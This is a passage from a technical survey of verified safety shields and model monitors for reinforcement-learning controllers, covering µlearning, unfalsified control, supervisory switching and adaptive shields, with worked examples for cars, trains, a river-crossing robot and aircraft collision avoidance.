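The runs with shifts also provide little evidence about free choice. A shift violates the model for one step, after which the cars again move as the model predicts, so the verified agent was inside its envelope for most of the drive. It was not compared with an agent that kept its restrictions after a shift, or with one that braked whenever the monitor failed. Either might have crashed just as rarely.

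The 2019 cruise control experiment is more informative here because the mismatch lasted for a whole episode. The same method crashed 204 times there in 1,000 training episodes. The earlier crashes happened in tests of finished policies, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that free choice works much less well when the model stays wrong.

### Steering back to the modelled states

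In a variant of Fulton and Platzer's method, the learner's goal after a monitor failure is to return to states that the model describes. This requires a monitor that measures how far an observation is from the model's prediction. For example, the equation v⁺ = v + at⁺ becomes the distance |v⁺ − v − at⁺|. The learner receives more reward when this distance is smaller.

They compared both versions with shifts of increasing frequency and counted the starting states that led to a crash:

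| Probability of a shift | Free choice | Steering back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Fulton and Platzer conclude that steering helps more as the shifts become more frequent, but the differences are too small to establish this. With free choice and 5% shifts, the count varied between 3 and 7 depending on the length of training. If such counts vary by about their square root, as counts of independent events do, 41 could easily have been 35. The paper reports no repeated runs. The slides for the talk have 24 in place of 34 in the last row, without explanation.

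Steering also depends on the assumption that states which fit the model are safer. This was plausible in the experiment, where the shifts happened at random whatever the agent did, but it can fail when the model is wrong about one particular action. On the road with b = 3, an agent with the b = 2 model expects a speed of 9 m/s after braking and measures 8.5 m/s, but speeding up produces no error. If agreement with the model is the only goal, the agent therefore speeds up towards the obstacle. A designer could avoid this by rewarding the spare distance, d − v²/4, instead of agreement.

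In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer list guarantees outside the modelled states as future work. They note that an agent loses its guarantee when the model is wrong, unless the deviation has a known bound.

### A verified last resort

Instead of letting the learner choose, the designer can specify one action for the agent to take when the surviving set is empty. In µlearning, this requires only one more line:

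```
if survivors is empty: a := brake
```

With b = 3, this stops the car 11 m before the obstacle. On ice, the car still crashes, but at 6.6 m/s instead of 9.5 m/s.

ModelPlex uses the same idea with a single model. If a learner proposes an action outside the envelope, the machine switches to a fallback that has a safety proof. The proof applies because the model is still right. After a model monitor fails, the model used in the proof may no longer be accurate, so the designer needs a separate reason to trust the fallback, such as a lower bound of 2 m/s² on the deceleration the brakes deliver.

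The last resort also works only if the agent has enough room. The agent may drive anywhere that is safe under its surviving candidates, and that can bring it too close to an obstacle if all of them are wrong. On a dry road, the agent may have ruled out b = 2 and b = 4 and come within 6.25 m of the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the brakes then deliver only 7 m/s², which rules out the last candidate, the agent hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

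Stopping is a natural last resort for a car on an empty road. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it would need a verified manoeuvre, such as a climb to a safe altitude.

### A broad model that always stays

If a broad backstop model, such as "at least 2", restricts the agent from the beginning, the car never gets closer to the obstacle than that model allows. When all the narrower candidates fail, the car is therefore still in a state that the backstop's proof covers. The designer only has to assume that the real environment stays within the backstop's bounds.

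The backstop makes the narrow candidates useless for safety. It blocks a car travelling at 10 m/s from speeding up unless there is 35.5 m of clear road ahead, no matter what the agent has learned about the brakes. Learning can still improve performance, but only within these fixed limits.

In slides on learning controllers for flying robots, Tomlin (2017) describes a design that uses this division. A nominal model with error bounds determines which states are safe in the worst case. A second model, which the agent updates as it flies, only improves performance, and the controller chooses the best action within the safe set.

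A designer can also hold the backstop in reserve and activate it when the other candidates are ruled out. The agent can then drive faster, but the backstop's guarantee holds only if the car is inside its safe region at that moment. The guarantee applies in the example with b = 3, where the car is 23.4 m away and the backstop requires 18.1 m. It does not apply to the car on the dry road, which is 6.25 m away when the backstop requires 25 m.

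How much the designer should restrict the agent in advance depends on how likely an unforeseen environment is and how bad it is for the car to drive slowly. µlearning's theorem accounts for neither factor because it assumes that unforeseen environments cannot occur.

### Building a new model while driving

After a failure, the agent has a measurement that contradicts all its candidates, and it can use this measurement to construct a new one. On the road with b = 3, the car slowed from 10 to 8.5 m/s in half a second, which suggests a rate of 3 m/s². The general proof covers every positive b, so the agent can insert b = 3 without any new proof. It then has to check the new model's initial condition:

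- With b = 3, the car has 23.4 m and needs 12.0 m. The condition is true, and the new model's guarantee applies from this state on, if the model is accurate.
- On ice, the measured rate is 1 m/s². The car has 23.1 m and needs 45.1 m. The condition is false, so the proof is valid but does not cover the state the car is in.

A single measurement is weak evidence for the new model, because it also fits a model in which braking force is proportional to speed. With such brakes the car would need 26.2 m to stop, which is more room than it has. The agent should therefore put every model that fits on a new list and take only actions that all of them allow. This starts a new µlearning run, and the old safety theorem applies to it if one of the new candidates is accurate and its initial condition is true.

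If the equations themselves have to change, the agent also needs a new proof, and computing one with a verification-preserving update may take more time than the car has.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer consider letting an agent with no candidates left use any model that might lead to reasonable behaviour, even without a proof. They would allow this only as a last resort, when no verified model fits the observations. Unlike free choice, this gives the agent predictions to plan with, but it provides no safety guarantee. Fulton and Platzer do not describe how the agent should choose such a model, and they did not test the idea.

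### Handing over to a person

A person can recognise a situation that nobody modelled, such as an oil spill or a detached trailer. Handing over control works only if someone is available and attentive, and the machine stays safe until they react.

On ice, the car reaches the obstacle 2.4 seconds after the models fail if it stops braking, and 2.9 seconds after if it keeps braking. A driver who needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel is too late either way. With b = 3, the car can brake to a stop in 2.8 seconds, and the driver then has no deadline for taking over. A handover therefore usually needs a last resort that keeps the system safe until the human takes control. Handovers are easier in slow processes. During an operation, for example, an anaesthetist is already in the room and may have minutes to respond to an unexpected change in a patient's blood pressure.

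The failed monitors can help the person who takes over. A message that the brakes delivered 1 m/s² when the models predicted at least 2 is more useful than a general alarm. Fulton and Platzer call explicit environment models the only lifeline when reality deviates from them, because without one the machine could not detect or correct for the deviation.

### Ruling out controllers instead of models

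Control engineers had already studied a related problem. Safonov and Tsao (1994), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, start with a set of candidate controllers and no model of the environment. They discard a controller once the data prove that it cannot meet the performance requirement. If the controller in use is discarded, the system switches to one that remains.

*Unfalsified Control Using an Ellipsoidal Unfalsified Region Applied to a Motion System* (van Helvoort, de Jager and Steinbuch, 2005) explains how the method can test controllers that it has never used. For each candidate controller, the program calculates a virtual reference, the target that would have made this controller produce exactly the recorded commands. It then checks whether the recorded behaviour would have been acceptable for that target.

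Suppose a cruise controller sets the acceleration to k times the difference between the target speed and the current speed. At 18 m/s, the recorded acceleration is 1 m/s². A controller with k = 0.5 would have issued this command for a target of 20 m/s, and one with k = 0.25 for a target of 22 m/s. If the car must stay within 3 m/s of the target, the recording falsifies k = 0.25, which implies the car was 4 m/s too slow, but not k = 0.5. The same recording can be used to test thousands of values of k.

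Van Helvoort and colleagues replaced the list of controllers with an ellipsoid of parameter values. Each measurement cuts off part of the ellipsoid, and the program encloses the rest in a new one. The new ellipsoid may include values that the data have ruled out, but it never excludes a value that is still consistent with the data. Similarly, µlearning's model monitors must not reject a model that is still consistent with the data.

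One test of the method used a motor that turned a load through a thin, flexible bar. The program recalculated the region a thousand times a second, and each cycle took 0.57 milliseconds on average. It changed the controller's four parameters only when the data falsified the current values. After 50 seconds, it had found a stable controller, but the controller was close to instability at 48 Hz, where the bar resonates. The data could not falsify it because the target signal moved at 1 Hz and never excited the resonance.

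Van Helvoort and colleagues say the only assumption is that at least one controller in the original set always meets the requirement. This resembles µlearning's assumption that one model is accurate. They write that the algorithm should be terminated if the remaining region becomes empty, but do not specify what should control the motor afterwards.

Unfalsified control also lacks a safety guarantee while it searches. If the requirement is that the car never hits the obstacle, the data falsify the controller in use only after the car has hit it, so the designer has to choose a stricter requirement that is violated before a collision. Safonov, in *Publications, Reports and Other Links*, recommends criteria that refer directly to sensor readings and commands, and advises against relying on noise models or other prior beliefs. µlearning depends on prior beliefs about the environment, which let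 its agent avoid a dangerous action before trying it. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025) continues the research on unfalsification for models with bounds on their own error.

### Switching to the closest model

Supervisory switching, another method from control engineering, cannot run out of candidates because it never discards any. The supervisor runs several models in parallel, each with its own controller, and compares their predictions with sensor measurements. It uses the controller whose model has had the smallest recent errors. To prevent rapid switching, it usually waits for a minimum time or requires another model's errors to be clearly smaller before switching. Older errors can count for less, so the supervisor can select a model that was wrong on a dry road once the road is wet.

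The designer has to assume that some model is close enough to reality for its controller to work. The model with the closest predictions can still be unsafe to use. Suppose the brakes deliver 3.2 m/s². After half a second of braking from 10 m/s, the car is moving at 8.4 m/s. The candidate with b = 4 predicted 8 m/s and the one with b = 2 predicted 9 m/s, so the supervisor chooses b = 4, which is closer. Its controller allows the car to come within 12.5 m of the obstacle at 10 m/s. The car needs 15.6 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

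An agent that has ruled out every candidate could choose the highest braking rate on the list that does not exceed the measured one. Here that is b = 2, which keeps the car safe if the brakes don't get weaker. On ice the measured rate is 1 m/s², which is lower than every candidate, so the rule gives no answer.

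## What if the unknown is a number or a function instead of a choice from a list?

A finite list of candidates leaves gaps between its values, and widening the candidates to close those gaps makes the car more cautious. Feng and colleagues instead leave the unknown quantity in the model as a symbol, prove the model safe for every value the symbol may have, and give the controller upper and lower bounds on that value. As measurements tighten these bounds while the machine runs, the controller permits more actions.

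They call the result an adaptive shield. A shield is a controller monitor combined with a safe fallback action.

### A train with an unknown response

In one of their examples, a train has to stop before the end of its permitted track. The learner chooses a commanded acceleration u between −B and A, but the train's real acceleration is θu + φ. The factor θ might reflect worn brakes, and φ a steady headwind. Both are constant, and the controller knows neither. It has three bounds, θlo ≤ θ ≤ θhi and φ ≤ φhi. With d for the remaining distance, the model reads:

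```
ctrl  ≡ u := *; ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A);
        ?(d ≥ vT + mT²/2 + (v + mT)²/(2r))
plant ≡ t := 0; {d' = −v, v' = θu + φ, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
safe  ≡ d ≥ 0
inv   ≡ r > 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2r)

where r = θlo·B − φhi   and   m = θhi·u + φhi
```

The unknowns appear only in the physics. The controller instead uses the bounds r and m, which do not appear in the physics. The bound r is the braking rate that the train is certain to reach, and m is the largest acceleration that a command u ≥ 0 can cause. The controller's test is the same as in the car model, with m in place of A and r in place of b.

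The table gives the effect of tighter bounds for a train at 20 m/s with A = B = 4 m/s² and T = 1 s.

| Bounds | Certain braking rate | Distance to stop | Distance needed for u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.5 to 1.5, φ up to 0.5 | 1.5 m/s² | 133 m | 257 m |
| θ from 0.9 to 1.1, φ up to 0.1 | 3.5 m/s² | 57 m | 108 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 exactly | 4 m/s² | 50 m | 94 m |

The printed test uses θhi for braking commands too, which makes it unsafe. Suppose the train has the bounds from the first row and is 140 m from the end of the track, moving at 20 m/s. For u = −2, the printed test uses a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and requires only 121 m, so it allows the command. But if θ and φ are both 0.5, the train slows at 0.5 m/s². One second later it is 120.25 m from the end, moving at 19.5 m/s, and needs 126.75 m to stop. For negative u, the largest possible acceleration is θlo·u + φhi. With that value,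 the test requires 146.5 m and rejects the command. The test also needs a separate case near standstill, because it assumes the train is still moving after T seconds. None of the paper's four case studies uses this model.

### What the designer has to prove

The designer writes the model, the invariant and the bounds, and a program generates the formulas that need a proof. Four of them concern the model:

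1. The invariant implies the safety condition.
2. Every control round preserves the invariant, as long as the bounds are correct.
3. Whenever the invariant and the bounds are true, at least one action passes the controller's tests.
4. Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.

The third formula covers µlearning's assumption that some action is always available. For the train, full braking always passes the controller's test, because with u = −B the largest possible acceleration is −r and the test simplifies to the invariant.

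The fourth is necessary because the bounds change while the train is moving. Suppose the invariant used the midpoint of the two bounds on θ. With bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, the midpoint is 1, and a train with B = 4 and φ = 0 would have an estimated stopping distance of 50 m from 20 m/s. If a measurement then lowered θhi to 1.1, the midpoint would drop to 0.8 and the estimate would rise to 62.5 m. A train 55 m from the end would then be outside the safe region, even though its position and speed had not changed. The actual invariant uses only θlo and φhi, and tightening either bound shortens the estimated stopping distance.

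### A track of unknown slope

An unknown can also be a function. In a second example, the train responds exactly to commands, but the slope of the track speeds it up or slows it down by f(x), which depends on its position x. On a descent of 1 in 100, f(x) is about 0.1 m/s². The controller does not know f, but the designer assumes two things about it:

- It never exceeds a known number F, which is smaller than the braking rate B.
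- Between any two points on the track, it changes by at most k for each metre of distance. This is a Lipschitz condition.

A controller that relied only on F would be very cautious. With B = 4 and F = 3, the train is certain to slow at only 1 m/s², so it needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the train also knows that f is at most 0.3 at its current position, and that k = 0.0025 per metre. It can then improve the estimate:

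1. The train certainly stops within 200 m.
2. Over 200 m, f can rise by at most 0.5, so it stays below 0.8.
3. The brakes therefore slow the train at 3.2 m/s² or more, and it stops within 62.5 m.

The value 0.3 is a local bound, which holds only at the train's position when the controller acts. The proof needs a bound that stays true while the train moves, so the model adds a variable y with the differential equation y' = kv. At 20 m/s, y rises by 0.05 m/s² every second. Ten seconds after the measurement, the estimated stopping distance has grown from 62.5 to 74 m. After 54 seconds, y has reached 3 and is no better a bound than F. Whenever the train obtains a local bound below the current y, the controller sets y to that bound.

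The invariant combines y with the three steps above:

d ≥ v²/(2(B − min(F, y + k·v²/(2(B − F)))))

While the train brakes, y increases because the train is still moving. The distance in which it is certain to stop is v²/(2(B − F)), and k times this distance shrinks at least as fast as y grows, so the sum y + k·v²/(2(B − F)) never increases. The steepest descent that had to be allowed for when the train began to brake therefore remains the worst case until it stops.

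### From noisy readings to bounds

At each step, the train may receive a reading ω = f(x) − η, where η is a random sensor error. Feng and colleagues designed a small language in which the designer specifies how readings may change a bound. For the slope, the designer writes three statements, where fhi is the local bound and the index i refers to an earlier step:

```
fhi := F
fhi := best i: fhi_i + k|x − x_i|
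fhi := aggregate i: ω_i + k|x − x_i| and η_i
```

The first supplies a default, the second carries an earlier bound over to the current position, and the third computes a new bound from readings. A new bound replaces the old one only if it is tighter.

Each statement generates a formula to prove, and none of these formulas involves probability. For the third statement, the designer has to prove that ω_i = f(x_i) − η_i implies

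f(x) ≤ ω_i + k|x − x_i| + η_i

This follows from the Lipschitz condition. Every term on the right is known except the error η_i. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it exceeds 5.61σ with a probability of 10⁻⁸. The shield therefore replaces η_i with 5.61σ, and the resulting bound is wrong with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸.

Averaging several readings reduces the allowance for noise. The true value f(x) can exceed the averaged bound only if the average error exceeds its allowance, which is 5.61σ/√n for n equally weighted readings. But older readings were taken further away, so they need a larger allowance for distance. The table assumes σ = 0.1 m/s², k = 0.0025 and a reading every 20 m.

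| Readings averaged | Allowance for distance | Allowance for noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

On a much smoother track, with k = 0.00001, the train would do best to average about 200 readings, for a total of 0.06.

For the train with unknown θ and φ, the language lets the designer compare readings from two different commands. Here the sensor measures the real acceleration, so ω = θu + φ − η. Subtracting a reading at u = −4 from one at u = 4 cancels φ and gives

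θ = (ω_j − ω_i)/8 + (η_j − η_i)/8

With σ = 0.1, the allowance for noise is about 0.1, so a single pair of readings is enough to bound θ between 0.9 and 1.1 if its true value is 1 and the readings happen to be exact. If both commands are the same, the statement has no effect, so a train that never varies its command learns nothing about θ. For φ, 32 readings at u = 0 give an allowance of 0.1. (The formula to prove for φ is that u_i ≤ 0 implies φ ≤ ω_i − θhi·u_i + η_i. The paper's appendix prints it with the two right-hand sides swapped.)

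A separate program, the inference policy, chooses which readings to average, how to weight them and how much error probability to accept. It may see where and when the train took readings but not their values, because if it could take 100 readings and use only the lowest, the chance of a wrong bound would rise from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶. The shield never uses a reading in more than one control round. The train's later positions may depend on earlier readings, so reusing those readings would indirectly select favourable ones.

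### Spending a safety budget

The designer sets a safety budget, which is the highest acceptable probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The shield subtracts each aggregation's error probability from the budget and skips any aggregation whose error probability exceeds what remains. A budget of 10⁻⁶ allows 100 aggregations with an error probability of 10⁻⁸ each. Once the budget is used up, the shield computes no new bounds from readings, but the train remains as safe as before.

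By the safety theorem, if the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant are true at the start, the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget. The proof uses induction over rounds, as in µlearning. In each round, the probability that the bounds become incorrect is at most the amount the shield has just deducted from the budget, and these amounts add up to at most the budget.

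When errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the allowance grows slowly as the error probability ε shrinks, from 3.1σ at ε = 10⁻³ to 6.0σ at ε = 10⁻⁹. For other errors, the shield can use more general inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the standard deviation, but its allowance is σ/√ε, which grows from 32σ to about 31,600σ over the same range. Hoeffding's inequality applies to bounded errors, and its allowance grows only in proportion to √ln(1/ε).

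Any inference policy is safe, so a learner can train it like any other policy. In one training mode, which Feng and colleagues call meta-learning, each episode gives the agent a different environment and a new budget. The agent observes the current bounds and the remaining budget, so it can learn when a tighter bound is worth the budget it uses and how to act so that useful readings become available. In µlearning, by contrast, a fixed elimination rate sets how often the agent experiments, regardless of the reward.

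### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the framework in simulation with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm. They compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield that never tightens its bounds. The agents without an adaptive shield still received the inferred bounds as input, so all agents had the same information. The figures are averages over three training runs. The return is the total reward per episode after training.

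| Case study | Return with no shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Training crashes with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean train | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Versatile train, uneven track | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Versatile train, smooth track | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Crossing the river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft encounter | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

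Neither kind of shielded agent crashed at these settings, during or after training. As in the cruise control experiment, the simulators followed the verified equations, so the experiment does not test whether the models are accurate. The unshielded agents also crashed after training in every case except the uneven track. Their crash rate was at most about 1 per 10,000 steps for the trains and the robot, and 25 per 10,000 steps for the aircraft.

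**The Sisyphean train** repeatedly climbs the same hill. It starts 1,000 m from the station at 30 m/s and must stop within the last 100 m. The slope is unknown, and the sensor error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s². The hand-written inference policy aggregates 20 readings at a time, each time using about 1/4,000 of the total budget of 10⁻³. By my arithmetic from these settings, Chebyshev's inequality requires an allowance of 77 m/s², far above F = 3. This explains why the agent using this policy scored 5.4, no better than the fixed shield.

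Hoeffding's inequality needs an allowance of only about 0.37 m/s², which is why it worked. But the error never exceeds 0.3, so a single reading plus 0.3 would give a tighter bound at no risk at all. The return also stayed between 6.8 and 7.0 when the budget ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁸. This case study therefore shows the value of tighter bounds but says little about the statistics. (The paper prints the hill's height parameter as 0.22 m, which would change the acceleration by only 0.002 m/s². A value of 220 m fits the other figures.)

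**The versatile train** runs on a new track in every episode and learns its own inference policy. One setting has an uneven track and a precise sensor (k = 0.002, σ = 0.001), and the other has a smooth track and an imprecise sensor (k = 0.00001, σ = 1).

| Inference policy | Uneven track, precise sensor | Smooth track, poor sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate every step | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Aggregate every 20 steps | 8.5 | 8.7 |
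| Learned | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the learned policy matches the best hand-written one in both settings, though it was slightly behind on the uneven track. It did well in both without manual tuning.

This case study also shows that a larger budget can lead to more crashes. On the smooth track, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes in training. Training lasted 400,000 steps with at most 100 steps per episode, so there were at least 4,000 episodes and the theorem allowed at least 400 crashes. With a budget of 10⁻³ per episode, the average was 0.3 crashes, and with 10⁻⁵ or less there were none.

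In **Crossing the river**, the unknown is in the safety condition instead of the physics. A robot has to find a bridge at night and cross it without falling into the water. The bridge extends 1 m to either side of an unknown centre. The robot can measure the centre only when it is within 5 m of the centre and has its lamp on, and the measurements improve as it approaches the river.

The shield lets the robot cross only at points that lie on the bridge for every bridge centre within the bounds, so the robot can cross only when the two bounds are at most 2 m apart. With a fixed shield, the robot never crosses and loses 0.1 points in each of its 50 steps, which explains the return of −5.0. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it detected the bridge, although no rule required it to explore.

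**The aircraft encounter** is a version of the ACAS X collision avoidance problem. Two aircraft will meet in 40 seconds, and the agent controls the vertical acceleration of one of them. The intruder may or may not follow the avoidance rules. If it starts higher, a compliant intruder never accelerates downwards, and if it starts lower, it never accelerates upwards. The shield has to treat a non-compliant intruder as an opponent that may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in either direction. With 30 seconds left, this possibility alone adds 1,350 m to the estimate of how high the intruder may be when they meet. (The paper gives the required separation as 500 m in one place and 200 m in another.)

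The agent may receive two independent signs that the intruder is compliant, one from a radio call after 5 seconds and one from the intruder's trajectory after 10. A non-compliant intruder produces each sign with probability 10⁻⁴. The budget is 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the agent needs both signs, which together have an error probability of 10⁻⁸. A compliant intruder produces both 81% of the time, which lets the agent avoid it with a gentler manoeuvre. With a budget of 10⁻³, one sign is enough, and the return rose from 6.6 to 8.9.

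### Bounds compared with a list

The framework can also represent a choice from a list, such as the two models in the aircraft encounter. The designer adds an unknown that is either 0 or 1 and makes the intruder's behaviour depend on it. µlearning could not make the same inference, because a non-compliant intruder may fly exactly like a compliant one, so no observation would contradict the non-compliant model.

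Bounds have a larger advantage over a list when the unknown is a number or a function. Ten unknown numbers need at most twenty bounds, however many values each could take. A list cannot contain every possible track profile. Feng and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier approach could handle the slope or aircraft examples. A list is still convenient when the candidates have quite different equations and controllers, since each has its own proof. With bounds, the designer has to fit all the possibilities into one model and find one invariant for it.

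The µlearning theorem rules out every unsafe state, but it does not account for sensor noise, which can make a monitor reject the accurate model. The adaptive shield allows a small probability of failure, which includes failures caused by noise. This probability is only as reliable as the assumed error distribution. Measuring how often a sensor's error exceeds 5.61σ would take well over 10⁸ readings, or more than three years at one reading per second.

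The four case studies required 32 proofs, because both trains share one set. KeYmaera X found 27 automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user can prove the other five in under an hour. The designer has to find the invariants, such as the one for the unknown slope, but never has to reason about probability. Fulton and Platzer's updates produce new proofs automatically, but only for the kinds of change their library covers. Running the shield took less than 15% of the training time, even though Feng and colleagues wrote it in unoptimised Python.

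### When the assumed family is wrong

If no model in the assumed family is right, neither theorem applies. µlearning has model monitors, so the agent may detect that every candidate has failed. The adaptive shield consists of a controller monitor, a fallback and the program that updates the bounds, none of which checks whether the train moves as the equations predict.

Suppose the train's observations have established that θ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and its brakes then overheat so that θ drops to 0.6. The shield never loosens a global bound, so it keeps using a braking rate of 3.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 57 m from 20 m/s. With φ = 0, the real rate is 2.4 m/s². A train that starts braking 57 m from the end of the track is still moving at about 11 m/s when it gets there.

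New readings might lower θhi to 0.7 while θlo is still 0.9. No value of θ satisfies both bounds, so a designer could raise an alarm when the bounds cross. The published algorithm does not include this check, and the alarm could come too late, as a model monitor's alarm can.

If the designer expects the brakes to fade, θ can be a function of time that changes by at most a known amount per second. The bounds on θ then widen between measurements, as they do for the slope. This is a gradual version of restoring discarded candidates in µlearning, with a proof that covers every moment between measurements. The method fails if the brakes fade faster than the designer assumed.

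*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its shield from a logical specification that lists the assumptions about the environment. When an observation violates an assumption, a program that learns logical rules from examples repairs the specification and builds a new shield from it. The paper contrasts this with the approach of Feng and colleagues, in which the parameters adapt but the structure of the proof stays fixed. Repair starts only after a violation, and the new assumptions are a guess based on the observations so far.

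### Other ways to use what the agent learns

Set-membership methods keep every parameter value that fits the data, given a fixed limit on the sensor error. If the error is at most 0.3 m/s², a measured braking rate of 3.8 means the true rate lies between 3.5 and 4.1. A second reading of 4.2 narrows this to between 3.9 and 4.1. As long as the limit is right, the true rate is certain to be in this range, so there is no probability of error to allow for.

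Control engineers can combine such a set with a control barrier function, a quantity that is never negative in safe states and that the controller must not let fall too quickly. For the car, one choice is the spare distance h = d − v²/(2·3.9). The controller might require that h shrink by no more than h metres per second, which works out as

a ≤ 3.9·(h/v − 1)

At 10 m/s, the car has to brake at 1.95 m/s² or more with 5 m to spare, and at 3.9 m/s² or more with nothing to spare. As the set of possible braking rates shrinks, the 3.9 figure can rise towards the true value. This simple condition assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of every T seconds. Kwon and colleagues note that finding a valid barrier function typically requires an explicit model or reliable bounds on the hidden parameters.

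A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at every point and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is large where there are few readings. A shield could use one to estimate the slope, taking the prediction plus several standard deviations as the slope's upper bound. The designer has to specify in advance how closely neighbouring values resemble each other, and Feng and colleagues object that the safety guarantee then depends on an assumption that is nearly impossible to check by experiment. Their own method assumes a Lipschitz constant, but a railway engineer can compare that with a survey of the track.

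Kwon and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each to infer hidden parameters. They varied gravity, friction and three other parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, then tested the agent on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Their full method increased the running time by 5% to 45%, depending on the task. They set the error rate of the prediction bounds to 2%. If a safe action exists at every step, their theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to the same 2%. If none of the sampled actions passes the check, the agent takes the one with the best safety score, which may still be unsafe.

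Two papers from 2026 learn the probabilities in an MDP instead of the constants in a differential equation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to compute, for each action, a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. Its shield plans for the worst case within these sets. The shield also has a budget, which covers bad luck in the environment instead of errors in the estimates.

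Suppose the remaining budget is 1%, and an action leads either to a risky state or to one from which the agent can stay perfectly safe. If each outcome has a probability of exactly 50%, the agent may enter the risky state with a budget of 2%. If the probability of the risky state is known from data only to be between 40% and 60%, the agent may enter that state with a budget of at most 1.67%. More data narrow the range, so the shield can permit more. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the learned sets, the shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. Their shield needs the data before the agent starts, whereas the train collects its readings on the way.

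*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield during learning. In most of its test environments, the agent had about as many safety violations as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In three environments, the reward dropped temporarily after an update, while the agent adapted to the new shield.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, assume known physics but obstacles that a robot discovers as it moves. They compute one shield per possible obstacle in advance. When the robot detects several obstacles, the program intersects their shields and then repeatedly removes states in which no action remains, like the backwards check that removes the dead end in the pedestrian example. These updates took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds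 per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield.
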